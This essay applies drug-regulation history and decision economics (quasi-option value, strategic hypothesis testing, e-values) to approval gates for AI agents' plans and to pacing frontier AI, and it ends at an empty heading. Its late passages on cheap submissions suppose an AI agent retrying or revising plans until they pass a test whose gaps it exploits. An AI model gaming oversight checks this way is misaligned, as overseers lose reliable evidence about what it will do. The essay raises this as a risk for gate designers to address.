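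The panels' review of the old drugs casts doubt on Peltzman's sales test, which assumes that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. The angina trials suggest that they often can't, since half the patients on placebo improved for months. A useless tablet could keep selling for decades, and the panels found no good evidence for 70 percent of the claims on labels that doctors had been reading for years.

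It is also unclear how much of the drop the law caused. Thalidomide had frightened companies as well as legislators, and companies might have become more careful even under the old rules. Drug discovery was also getting harder in other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had introduced milder controls. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter law, regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline but not all of it.

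Comparisons with Britain also supported the complaint of a "drug lag", that Americans waited years for medicines already in use abroad. In *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. By the end of 1976 the biggest gaps had narrowed, but the United States was still behind in drugs for heart disease, peptic ulcers, depression, epilepsy and migraine.

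When approval is delayed, people can die without ever learning that a drug might have saved them. Wardell estimated that practolol, a British beta blocker for heart disease, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right that beta blockers save lives after a heart attack, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. Waiting therefore protected Americans from practolol but denied some of them the benefits of safer beta blockers.

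Much of the lag came from waiting for reviewers rather than from running trials. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and reviews became much faster. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that the median review between 2001 and 2010 took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 in Canada. The FDA had closed the gap while still requiring controlled trials. Faster review doesn't shorten the trials, which take up most of the time.

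Critics also argue that the FDA never has to weigh the cost of one more study. An essay from the Hoover Institution criticizes the agency for refusing to approve the diet drug Contrave without long heart trials, and says companies had scrapped trials of four new diabetes drugs because of rising costs. Its author would warn patients about a possible small risk and let them decide, and would make the FDA pay from its own budget for any trial it wanted. The second idea is clever because an agency that had to choose between trials would consider which was most likely to change a decision. But the essay treats the heart trials as an expensive way of finding "a minor elevated cardiac risk". EMPA-REG OUTCOME showed that such a trial can find something much more valuable, which patients given only a warning would never have learned. The four abandoned drugs still count against requiring these trials,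 though nobody knows what the drugs would have done.

Testing rules can also do harm in a less obvious way, by steering research towards whatever is quick to test. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) point out in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that companies usually patent a drug before they test it in people, so each year of trials uses up a year of patent protection. To show that a drug prolongs life, a company has to wait for patients to die, which takes much longer in early cancer than in late cancer. The company will therefore prefer drugs for late cancer, even if a drug for early cancer would save more years of life.

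The data fit this prediction. Companies run more trials for cancers and stages of disease with short survival times. This pattern is weaker in publicly funded trials and for blood cancers, where the FDA has long accepted measurements that take less time than survival. The paper estimates from these comparisons that Americans who developed cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life in total because of underinvestment in long-term research.

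Accepting quick measurements more often would risk approving drugs like torcetrapib, which did well on the quick measurement but killed people. Approvals based on weak evidence may also change what later applicants do. Sachs, Price and Zettler, in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, describe the agency's decision in 2016 to approve a muscular dystrophy drug after an uncontrolled trial with twelve patients. Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, objected that this would encourage other companies to apply before doing the work needed to find out whether their drugs helped anyone. Another remedy would leave the tests unchanged but start a company's period of exclusive sales when its drug is approved, so that a long trial would no longer shorten it. On that view, much of the distortion arises because patents run during trials, rather than from the demand for evidence itself.

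### Separating the tests from the review

We cannot tell from these cases how much of the benefit comes from testing and how much from review, because governments tend to change both at once. The 1962 amendments changed the required evidence and the FDA's powers at the same time, within months of a disaster that had changed how everyone thought about drugs. Any before-and-after comparison, whether by a critic or a defender of the FDA, mixes the effects of all three changes. Comparing the two device routes has a similar problem, because they differ in the evidence they require, how closely reviewers look, and the kind of device they handle.

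The diabetes rule comes closest to isolating the effect of demanding evidence. In 2008 the list of things companies had to show changed, while the agency, its reviewers and its power of refusal stayed largely the same, and the drugs treated the same disease before and after. Within a few years doctors knew far more about what diabetes drugs did to the heart. The 2016 chemicals reform was closer to the opposite change, because it strengthened the duty to review but still required no standard set of tests. In the Lutrexin case, the reviewer could see that the evidence was poor but had no power to ask for more.

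The diabetes trials still depended on a regulator that could refuse the drugs and, as with Vioxx, on someone thinking to ask about the heart. This time two outside researchers raised the question by pooling trials that other people had run for a different purpose. An AI developer facing a similar approval requirement would learn most from tests broad enough to detect something their author had not thought of.

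## Deciding whether an approval gate is worth the delay

The 2008 diabetes rule made drugs slower and more expensive to develop, but doctors learned how those drugs affect the heart. A different rule could have caused the same delay without anyone learning anything. Anyone setting up an approval gate for AI therefore has to ask what people will learn during the delay. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out how to value what is learned by waiting.

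### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can build a road through a forest now or later. It can't restore the forest afterwards, and it doesn't yet know how much the forest is worth. A standard cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with its average and compares that with the value of the road. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached the same conclusion about land development. Waiting lets the government learn what the forest is worth while it can still choose not to build. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value".

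Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, with two periods and a choice between leaving the land alone and developing all of it:

QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

QOV is the quasi-option value, and B₂ is the net benefit in the second period. The number in the brackets is 0 if the land is still wild and 1 if it has been developed. θ (theta) stands for what is unknown at the start, such as whether the forest contains a useful plant. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the larger of the two numbers. The first term is the average benefit if the government learns θ before choosing, and the second is the average benefit if it has to choose using averages alone. Knowing θ can't make the choice worse on average, so QOV is never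 negative.

Writing B₁ for the net benefit in the first period, the government should develop the land immediately only if

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] > B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} + QOV

The benefits of acting now may exceed the quasi-option value. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, doubted that the quasi-option value was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that Freeman had confused this value with the total advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative.

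The same arithmetic works for a plan gate. Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's servers proposes to move the customer records to a new database and erase the old one. The plan has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. A sound plan gains the company 100, and a harmful one loses 1,500 because it corrupts records that nobody can recover. The figures are illustrative, and the unit could be a thousand dollars.

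Approving every plan like this would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60 on average. Without more information the company should refuse, which is worth 0. If it could find out for free which plans were sound, it would approve those and refuse the rest, for an average of 90. The quasi-option value is therefore 90, and no gate for these plans can be worth more than that.

### Where the information comes from

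The formula assumes that a government that waits will learn θ. Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the information arrives by itself, comes only from going ahead, or has to come from a test.

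Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives by itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, similarly assume that society learns about the risks of AI over time, and conclude that it should adopt AI gradually. In the migration example, the maker of the new database might be due to publish a list of known faults on Friday. The company would need to pause until then, but it wouldn't have to ask the agent for anything.

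Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. For example, a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed off California. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. They credit the point to Freeman and to Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984). Using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (1997) shows that the usual reason for caution about irreversible steps can disappear when only such a step yields information.

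In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes a similar argument about AI. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behaviour only once many people use it. Gans finds that if regulators can learn about such harms only from real use, and can reverse adoption, faster adoption is better, even for a regulator who expects slightly more harm than good. Laboratory tests are a good substitute for real use only when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans thinks this is more often true of drugs and buildings than of systems that interact with human behaviour.

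Suppose the fault in the migration plan would show up only when customers started using the new database. Pausing for a week or a year would leave the chance of harm at one in ten and the value of approval at −60. The company should refuse, and it might as well do so on the first day. Going ahead could make sense only if the company could use what it learned later. If it had two identical databases, moving the first would lose 60 on average but reveal whether to move the second. That knowledge is worth 90, for a total of 30. Trying the plan on a few records first might reveal the same thing with a smaller expected loss, which is one reason to approve plans in steps.

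The remaining possibility is that someone can get the information without taking the irreversible step, but has to do some work for it. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were like this. Their example in *Option Value* (1989) is a wild relative of corn that botanists found by searching a remote mountain region of Mexico. It grows back every year and resists several diseases, so breeders might use it to produce cheaper corn. Using partly hypothetical numbers, they put the option value of leaving the habitat alone at $328 million, although they expected development to bring larger future benefits than preservation. The information came from the search and the breeding research, and clearing the land would not have added to it.

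Fisher and Hanemann can use the same formula for this case as for information that arrives by itself, because the learning doesn't depend on development in either case. But the difference matters to someone designing a gate, because the list of faults will appear on Friday whatever the company does, whereas nobody will search the mountains unless someone organises and pays for it. If the gate only imposes a pause, the agent may resubmit the same plan a week later with the same evidence. To get the quasi-option value, the company has to make the test a condition of approval.

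*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. If the firm waits, it sees how far the technology advances but learns nothing about how to use AI with its own data and staff. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns from it exceeds its cost. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify a pilot, and the same applies to an approval gate.

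The same issue arises in proposals to slow all AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a slower pace so that risk prevention can keep up, and adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. How much protection extra time provides depends on how productive the safety research is, which nobody has measured.

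Gan's main scenario, which uses guesses from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the lab develops at full speed. If the lab does safety research first, then develops on its original schedule while putting its spare computing power into safety, the chance falls to 8 percent, provided the research is productive enough. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. A pause in which all the computing power goes to customers would lengthen their exposure to the current model and produce no safety research.

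Anthropic has since promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this pause as far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The value of the pause depends on its length, on what Anthropic learns about the model in that time, and on whether a bad result would extend it.

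### Comparing a reviewer with a rehearsal

Many plan gates rely on a reviewer who reads each plan and approves or rejects it. Suppose the reviewer in the migration example catches 30 percent of harmful plans and also rejects 10 percent of sound ones. The reviewer might miss harmful plans because they go wrong on a few old records in an unusual format, which can't be seen from the plan. If the company carries out every approved plan, it gains an average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 per proposed plan from the sound ones and loses 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,500 = 105 from the harmful ones. The net result is −24, which is better than approving every plan but worse than refusing them all.

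The company would do better to refuse every plan than to approve those that pass review. Before the review, 10 percent of plans are harmful, and among those that pass, about 8 percent are. If a harmless plan gains 100 and a harmful one loses 1,500, approval is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 100/1,600, or 6.25 percent. The review provides some information, but too little to change the decision to refuse.

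Now suppose the company requires the agent to rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. The rehearsal costs 5, catches 90 percent of harmful plans and rejects 5 percent of sound ones. Sound plans bring in 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5, and harmful plans that pass cost 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,500 = 15. After paying for the rehearsal, the company keeps 65.5, most of the 90 it would make with perfect information. Only about 1 percent of the plans that pass are harmful. The person reading the result needs little foresight, because they can see the damaged records in the copy.

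A general formula shows how good a check has to be. Let p be the probability that a plan is harmful, G the gain from a sound plan and L the loss from a harmful one. Let c be the catch rate, r the share of sound plans that the check rejects and k its cost. The gate is worth

(1 − p)(1 − r)G − p(1 − c)L − k

Refusing everything is worth 0, so the break-even catch rate is the value of c that makes this expression 0:

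c = 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − r)G − k] / (pL)

The break-even rate is 1 − 81/150 = 46 percent for the reviewer and 1 − 80.5/150, also about 46 percent, for the rehearsal. The two rates are close because the rehearsal's cost of 5 almost cancels the 4.5 it saves by rejecting fewer sound plans. The unaided reviewer falls well short of the break-even rate, and the rehearsal is far above it.

In practice, the 0.1 probability of harm would be uncertain. The unaided reviewer improves on both blanket approval and blanket refusal only if between about 2 and 8 percent of plans are harmful, while the rehearsal does so between about 0.7 and 37 percent. A company with only a rough idea of the risk can therefore be fairly confident in requiring the rehearsal, but it can't tell whether the reviewer is useful. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably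 less than the ordinary valuation of the forest. Similarly, much of the work in judging a gate is estimating how often plans go wrong and how much harm that causes.

### When the company can undo the harm

A company with a good backup may be able to reverse a bad migration, but it will still lose some time and perhaps some customers. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. To decide whether a gate is worth the delay, a company can estimate the loss from a harmful plan that would remain after it has repaired what it can. The table varies only that loss in the example, and refusing everything is always worth 0.

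| Loss from a harmful plan | Approve everything | Unaided review | Required rehearsal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 74 | 79.5 | Approve everything |
| 500 | 40 | 46 | 75.5 | Rehearsal |
| 1,500 | −60 | −24 | 65.5 | Rehearsal |
| 15,000 | −1,410 | −969 | −69.5 | Refuse everything |

If the company can repair a bad migration for 100, any check costs more than it saves. The rehearsal becomes worthwhile when the loss reaches about 106. At a loss of 15,000, a test must catch about 95 percent of harmful plans to break even. A test that catches 90 percent is therefore not good enough, and the company should either find a better one or refuse the plan.

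The benefit of the rehearsal also depends on the size of the loss. At a loss of 500, the company would approve all the plans without a check, so the rehearsal helps by stopping harmful ones. At 1,500, the company would refuse them all without a check, so the rehearsal helps by letting sound ones go ahead. People who object that testing requirements slow innovation usually have the first situation in mind, but in the second, a testing requirement makes approval possible.

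### When waiting is expensive

The example so far assumes that delay costs nothing. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the original example, the rehearsal is worth 65.5 more than refusal, so the company can afford up to 65.5 in delay costs per plan. If tying up its engineers for the rehearsal costs more than that, the company should refuse the plan without testing it.

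What happens to the old system during the delay also matters. The OECD chapter notes that a government that postpones climate spending to learn more may suffer irreversible warming while it waits. Gan similarly assumes that an AI model already in use remains dangerous during a pause in development.

Suppose the old database has a security flaw, so that staying on it loses the company 80 instead of nothing, and the outcomes of the migration are unchanged. Refusing everything is now worth −80, so approving everything, at −60, is better. The rehearsal is worth 54.7, which includes the loss from staying on the flawed database in the 13.5 percent of cases where the plan fails the test. That is almost 115 better than approving without a test, so even a fairly slow rehearsal would still be worth having.

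The unaided reviewer also becomes useful here. Following the reviewer's decisions is worth about −34, compared with −60 for approving everything. The reviewer is no better at spotting harmful plans than before, but refusal is no longer a safe alternative, so even weak information can improve the decision. Anyone who calls for refusal in every doubtful case has to show that leaving things as they are is harmless.

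### When the reviewer can see the problem

Human judgement can justify a gate without any test if the reviewer is good enough. Suppose the reviewer in the original example is an engineer who has seen many such migrations and catches 70 percent of harmful plans while still rejecting 10 percent of sound ones. The gate is now worth 81 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,500 = 36. At a catch rate of about 90 percent, the engineer would match the rehearsal. EPA scientists had this kind of foresight about which chemicals would persist in the environment, but the heart specialists who reviewed the old angina tablets did not.

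The rehearsal is worth adding even with the better engineer. If the two checks make mistakes independently, and the company rehearses only the plans that the engineer passes, the gate is worth about 68. Putting the weaker reviewer in front of the rehearsal lowers its value from 65.5 to about 62, because the good plans that the reviewer rejects are worth more than the extra harmful plans caught. The value falls further if the reviewer and the rehearsal tend to miss the same harmful plans. A company that already has a good test should therefore be wary of adding another approval just because it seems prudent.

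### Does the gate need an evidence demand?

A company or regulator can settle this with rough numbers, in the following order.

1. Estimate the gain from a sound plan or model, the loss from a harmful one after any repairs, the chance of harm, and the cost of leaving things as they are. Work out whether blanket approval or blanket refusal is better. Any gate has to beat that choice.
2. Write down what the decision-maker will know at the end of the wait that nobody knows now, and where the knowledge will come from. If there is no answer, drop the pause and make the better blanket choice now.
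3. If the information will arrive by itself, wait for it as long as it is worth more than the delay costs. The gate needs a date but no evidence demand.
4. If the gate relies on a reviewer's judgement, estimate the catch rate from plans whose outcomes are known, and include the sound plans that the reviewer would reject. Review alone justifies the gate only if it beats the better blanket choice.
5. Look for a test that the applicant can run without taking the irreversible step. If adding it improves the result after its cost and delay, make it a condition of approval and say in advance which results would lead to refusal.
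6. If people can learn only by going ahead, see whether a smaller or reversible first step would teach them enough. Otherwise return to the better blanket choice, since a longer review will not improve it.

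## Setting the standard of proof so that weak applicants do not apply

The database migration example assumed that one plan in ten is harmful. In practice, that share depends partly on how strict the review is, because applicants see what gets approved before deciding what to submit. Lax review attracts harmful plans that stricter review might deter. In the example, the rehearsal beat refusing every plan only while fewer than about 37 percent of plans were harmful, so a company with a good test could still lose its benefit by attracting too many harmful plans.

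Most drugs that companies test in people never reach a reviewer. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, gathered records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them, or 16.7 percent, to the FDA, and had abandoned the rest or left them without a decision. Some of those drugs had failed their trials and others would not have sold well, so we can't tell from this figure how many submissions the FDA's standard deterred.

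### Who sets the standard, and when

In Carpenter and Ting's model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows how good a product is, but the firm has a better first guess. The firm can run up to two experiments, whose results everyone sees. At each stage it can submit the product, test again or give up, and both testing and submitting cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and decides after seeing the results. Firms with promising products and a good first result tend to submit early. Those with worse results either quit or test again to try to improve their record.

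Setting the standard of proof to deter weak applicants keeps out the worst products, but not those that are only slightly substandard. If the regulator always approved a certain record of evidence, firms with these products would apply whenever they achieved it. The regulator therefore rejects some applications with that record at random, just often enough that these firms have nothing to gain by applying. As a result, it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones.

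In this model, making submission more expensive leads to more wrongful approvals. The regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality, so it approves more applications, including more bad ones. This can happen because the regulator chooses how to respond only after the application arrives. If it fixed its standard beforehand, a higher cost would only keep weak firms away.

Carpenter and Ting tested some of their predictions on American drugs, counting an approval as a probable mistake if serious safety warnings or withdrawals abroad followed. As their model predicts, mistakes became rarer as firms gained experience among larger firms with long development times. The model predicts the opposite for short development times, but the clearest support for that came from a sample of only 18 drugs. The evidence on submission costs was inconsistent.

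A central question in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) is who sets the standard of proof, and when. In the paper's model, a firm and an evaluator start with the same belief about the chance that a product is good. The firm pays for research, everyone sees the results, and the belief moves up or down. The firm gains from approval whether or not the product is good, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The firm gives up if the belief falls far enough, and the evaluator approves the product if it rises far enough.

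They compare three ways of dividing control:

| Arrangement | Who commits to what | Evidence needed for approval | When the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant authority | The firm applies once and will do no more research; the evaluator can only say yes or no | Least | Latest |
| No commitment | Nobody commits; the evaluator can keep asking for more research | Most | Earliest |
| Evaluator commitment | The evaluator fixes the standard before the research starts | In between | In between |

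From top to bottom, these arrangements roughly match American drug law before 1938, from 1938 to 1962, and since 1962.

Under applicant authority, the firm stops its research as soon as approval is barely worthwhile for the evaluator. In the migration example, that happens when the chance that a plan is sound reaches 93.75 percent. An evaluator who can ask for more research will usually do so, since the firm pays for it. The firm expects this and gives up sooner on products that look doubtful. The evaluator can get the firm to continue its research by promising a somewhat lower standard at the start, which leaves both sides better off.

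The social benchmark is what one person would do if they paid for the research, made the decision and received everyone's gains and losses. If research is free and waiting does no harm, evaluator commitment meets this benchmark, while applicant authority lets through too many bad products. Once research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, applicant authority does better. Firms then give up too early under all three arrangements because they ignore what other people would gain from the research, and a stricter standard makes them give up even earlier. The evaluator also ignores the firm's profit, so it may demand more evidence than is worth collecting.

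This is a good argument against endless requests for one more study. But the benchmark counts a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients, which many people would reject. The model also assumes that the firm starts with no private knowledge, so no applicant knows that its product is worthless. In the work that follows, the main reason for a strict standard is to keep such applicants out.

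### The cost of a trial and the reward for passing

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, assume that firms know whether their drugs work and the regulator does not. Suppose that a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $100 million, and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing the trial, compared with 80 percent for a good drug. A firm with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million), so it doesn't apply. A firm with a good drug would gain $70 million on average, so it does, and every approved drug works.

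If approval is instead worth $1 billion, the same firm can expect $50 million from the same trial, an average gain of $40 million after paying for the trial, so it applies. If there are 20 useless drugs for every good one and firms test them all, then on average one useless drug passes by luck for every 0.8 good drugs that pass. Useless drugs therefore make up 1/1.8, or 56 percent, of approvals, even though the test is as accurate as before, because the larger prize makes them worth testing.

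To find how strict the test must be, let α be the false-pass rate, C the cost of the trial and R the reward for approval. A firm that knows its drug is useless expects to make αR − C, and it has no reason to apply if

α ≤ C / R

The limit is 10 percent for the $100 million drug and 1 percent for the $1 billion drug. The firm breaks even at exactly the limit, so a cautious regulator would choose a slightly lower percentage.

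A stricter test also makes it harder for good drugs to pass. If the trial's errors follow a normal distribution, cutting the false-pass rate from 5 percent to 1 percent reduces a good drug's chance of passing from 80 percent to about 56 percent. Even then, if every firm with a useless drug kept applying, useless drugs would make up 26 percent of approvals. The rule eliminates that share by making it pointless for those firms to apply.

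A bigger trial does better on both counts because it distinguishes good drugs from bad ones more reliably and costs more to enter. If cost rises in proportion to the number of patients, a $15 million trial could have a false-pass rate of 1.5 percent and would pass a good drug about 81 percent of the time.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, had already derived the same limit. The paper also gives a reason for strict tests, which make more sense if a lenient test would attract many bad applications. Strict tests are otherwise hard to justify. A regulator that faced a fixed set of products, and cared equally about both kinds of mistake, would choose whichever treatment did better in the trial, even by a small margin. According to an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), justifying the usual 5 percent test for a fixed set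 of products would mean treating the harm from a bad approval as about 102 times as important as an equal benefit lost through a bad rejection. That is more caution than most people have.

The rule can also show that a standard is too strict. For the $100 million drug, the regulator could raise the false-pass rate from 5 percent to 10 percent without attracting firms that know their drugs are useless, and a good drug's chance of passing would rise to about 89 percent. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this problem when firms also choose how many patients to enrol, and identifies a critical threshold below which no firm with an ineffective product applies. Making the test stricter than that only deters firms with good products, especially products with small markets.

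In their model, a firm with an ineffective product always runs the smallest trial the regulator will accept, because a larger one would cost more and be more likely to show that the product doesn't work. A minimum trial size therefore helps deter such firms, which could otherwise run a tiny study and hope for a lucky result.

### What the rule implies for the FDA

Tetenov estimates the limit at about 15 percent for an average phase III trial, which would make the FDA's usual standards look very strict. Hossain and colleagues find that 5 percent is about right for drugs with typical revenue, but that the limit for a cancer drug earning around $5 billion is between 10 and 20 percent.

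Bates and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion by calculating what a firm could earn from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's standards. They assume that the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the firm's average gain or loss for different profits after approval.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion profit | $10 billion profit | $100 billion profit |
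|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, only one of which has to succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

Testing a placebo starts to pay when the profit from approval exceeds $50 million divided by the chance of passing. That threshold is $80 billion under the strictest standard, $10 billion under the middle one and about $1 billion under the loosest. The FDA rarely applies the loosest standard, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

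Much of the disagreement comes from what each analysis counts as the cost of applying. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, which brings the typical fixed cost for a cancer drug to about $650 million. But a firm deciding whether to test a compound it has already developed can't recover what it spent on development, so only the cost of the remaining trials can deter it. Bates and colleagues have the better figure for that decision, and they point out that companies have a huge supply of abandoned compounds. However, they deliberately chose a low trial cost, reasoning that a firm hoping for a lucky result would run a small, cheap trial.

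Their table leaves out several things that would discourage such a firm. The FDA looks at more than whether a result is statistically significant, insurers may not pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and the firm has a reputation to lose. The table also assumes that a useless drug sells as well as a good one. Hossain and colleagues think this is unlikely for the biggest sellers, because doctors and safety monitoring would generally expose a drug that doesn't work. That argument is less reassuring given that doctors prescribed the old angina tablets for years without being able to tell whether they worked. I would therefore read the table as a warning that loosening the standard changes what companies find worth testing, not as a forecast of how many placebos they will submit.

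### Firms that have doubts about their own drugs

Firms rarely know for certain that a drug is useless, and the rule does much less to deter those that only suspect it. In the $100 million example, a firm needs a 10 percent chance of approval to break even. A firm that thinks its drug is 93 percent likely to be useless has about that chance, because useless drugs pass 5 percent of the time and effective ones pass 80 percent of the time.

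The regulator can still learn something from a firm's decision to apply. A profit-seeking firm will apply only if it thinks its overall chance of passing is at least C/R. The chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most α. The share of approved drugs that are useless is therefore at most αR/C, provided firms judge their own chances correctly. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) proves a tighter limit and extends the argument to risk-averse firms.

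A test with a 5 percent false-pass rate for a $100 million drug therefore guarantees only that at least half of the approved drugs work. To ensure that no more than one in ten approved drugs is useless, the regulator would have to set the false-pass rate at a tenth of C/R, which is 1 percent for the $100 million drug and 0.1 percent for the $1 billion drug. Firms that are too optimistic about their own products would weaken even this guarantee.

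### Letting the reward grow with the evidence

A regulator that sets one pass mark needs to know how much the firm stands to earn, which the firm may not want to disclose. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the firm's profit at a level that depends on the strength of its evidence, which they measure with an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the product is useless. The e-value works like the payout from a $1 bet that the product is good, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the product is useless.

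For example, suppose a useless product succeeds in half of all test cases and a good one in 80 percent. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a useless product, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. After ten cases, the score is about 7 with eight successes, 27 with nine and 110 with ten.

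The regulator then lets the firm earn up to C times the score. If the firm spent $10 million on the test, it could make a profit of up to about $275 million with nine successes and $1.1 billion with ten. A firm with a useless product can't expect to get back more than it spent. Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts with this property protect a regulator in the worst case, when it has no idea how many applicants have useless products.

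The firm can also choose a version that pays R if the product passes and nothing if it fails. The rules then require the firm to pick a test with a false-pass rate of C/R, which it can calculate from its own sales forecast. This is difficult to apply in practice because the FDA has no power to cap a drug's profits. A regulator might instead limit how widely the firm can sell the product.

E-values are also useful when evidence arrives gradually. With an ordinary significance test, a firm that checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look good gives a useless product many chances to pass. An e-process, such as the score in the example, is a running score that averages at most 1 for a useless product, no matter when the firm stops.

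Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, use e-processes to design contracts for trials with no fixed end. If the firm receives its whole reward when it stops, the regulator can pay C times the final score. If the firm receives money along the way, the regulator can set milestones for the score, a₁ to a_K, and allow a reward r_j the first time the score reaches a_j. A useless product has at most a 1/a_j chance of ever getting there, so that reward costs the regulator at most r_j/a_j on average. Firms with useless products can't expect to profit as long as

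r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … + r_K/a_K ≤ C

For example, if entry costs $10 million, the regulator could allow a reward of $100 million when the score reaches 20 and another $1 billion when it reaches 200. Each reward divided by its score is $5 million, so together they use the full $10 million limit. If the firm were willing to wait, the regulator could instead allow $2 billion at 200. Early rewards reduce later ones because the regulator can't take them back if the evidence gets worse.

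### When applying costs almost nothing

All of these rules depend on the applicant having to spend money. Tetenov observed that in many fields people could produce an unlimited number of bad proposals with almost no effort, such as thousands of school reforms. The expense of a trial stops them from doing so. An AI agent may be able to write a plan, run the required test and submit the result for the price of a little computing.

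Suppose each submission costs $10 and the agent's operator gains $1,000 if the gate approves the plan. Submitting bad plans then loses money on average only if the gate approves fewer than 1 percent of them. At 5 percent, each bad plan costs $10 to submit and brings in $50 on average. If the cost of a submission falls to 10 cents, the limit falls to 0.01 percent.

The agent can also retry the test. Fourteen independent attempts at a test with a 5 percent false-pass rate give a 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent, chance of at least one pass, and they cost at most $140. But repetition alone doesn't defeat the rule. If the false-pass rate is 0.5 percent and every attempt costs $10, a bad plan needs 200 attempts on average to pass, so the agent spends an average of $2,000 to gain $1,000. The rule can fail when later attempts are cheaper than the first, or when the agent can practise on the test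 without the gate counting it.

Cheap testing also makes a strict standard easier to meet. If a bad plan succeeds in half of the test cases and a good one in 80 percent, a test with a 1 percent false-pass rate needs roughly 25 cases to pass about 80 percent of good plans. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.01 percent takes only about 55 cases. A hundredfold fall in the cost of applying can therefore be offset by a test little more than twice as long.

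But a longer test helps only if bad plans pass by luck. A plan may also pass because the test doesn't measure its flaw, as happened with the drug Vioxx. If the copy of the database lacks the few old records that the migration would damage, the plan will pass every rehearsal. An agent that keeps revising its plan until it passes may end up with one that exploits such a gap, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

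### Putting a price on failed attempts

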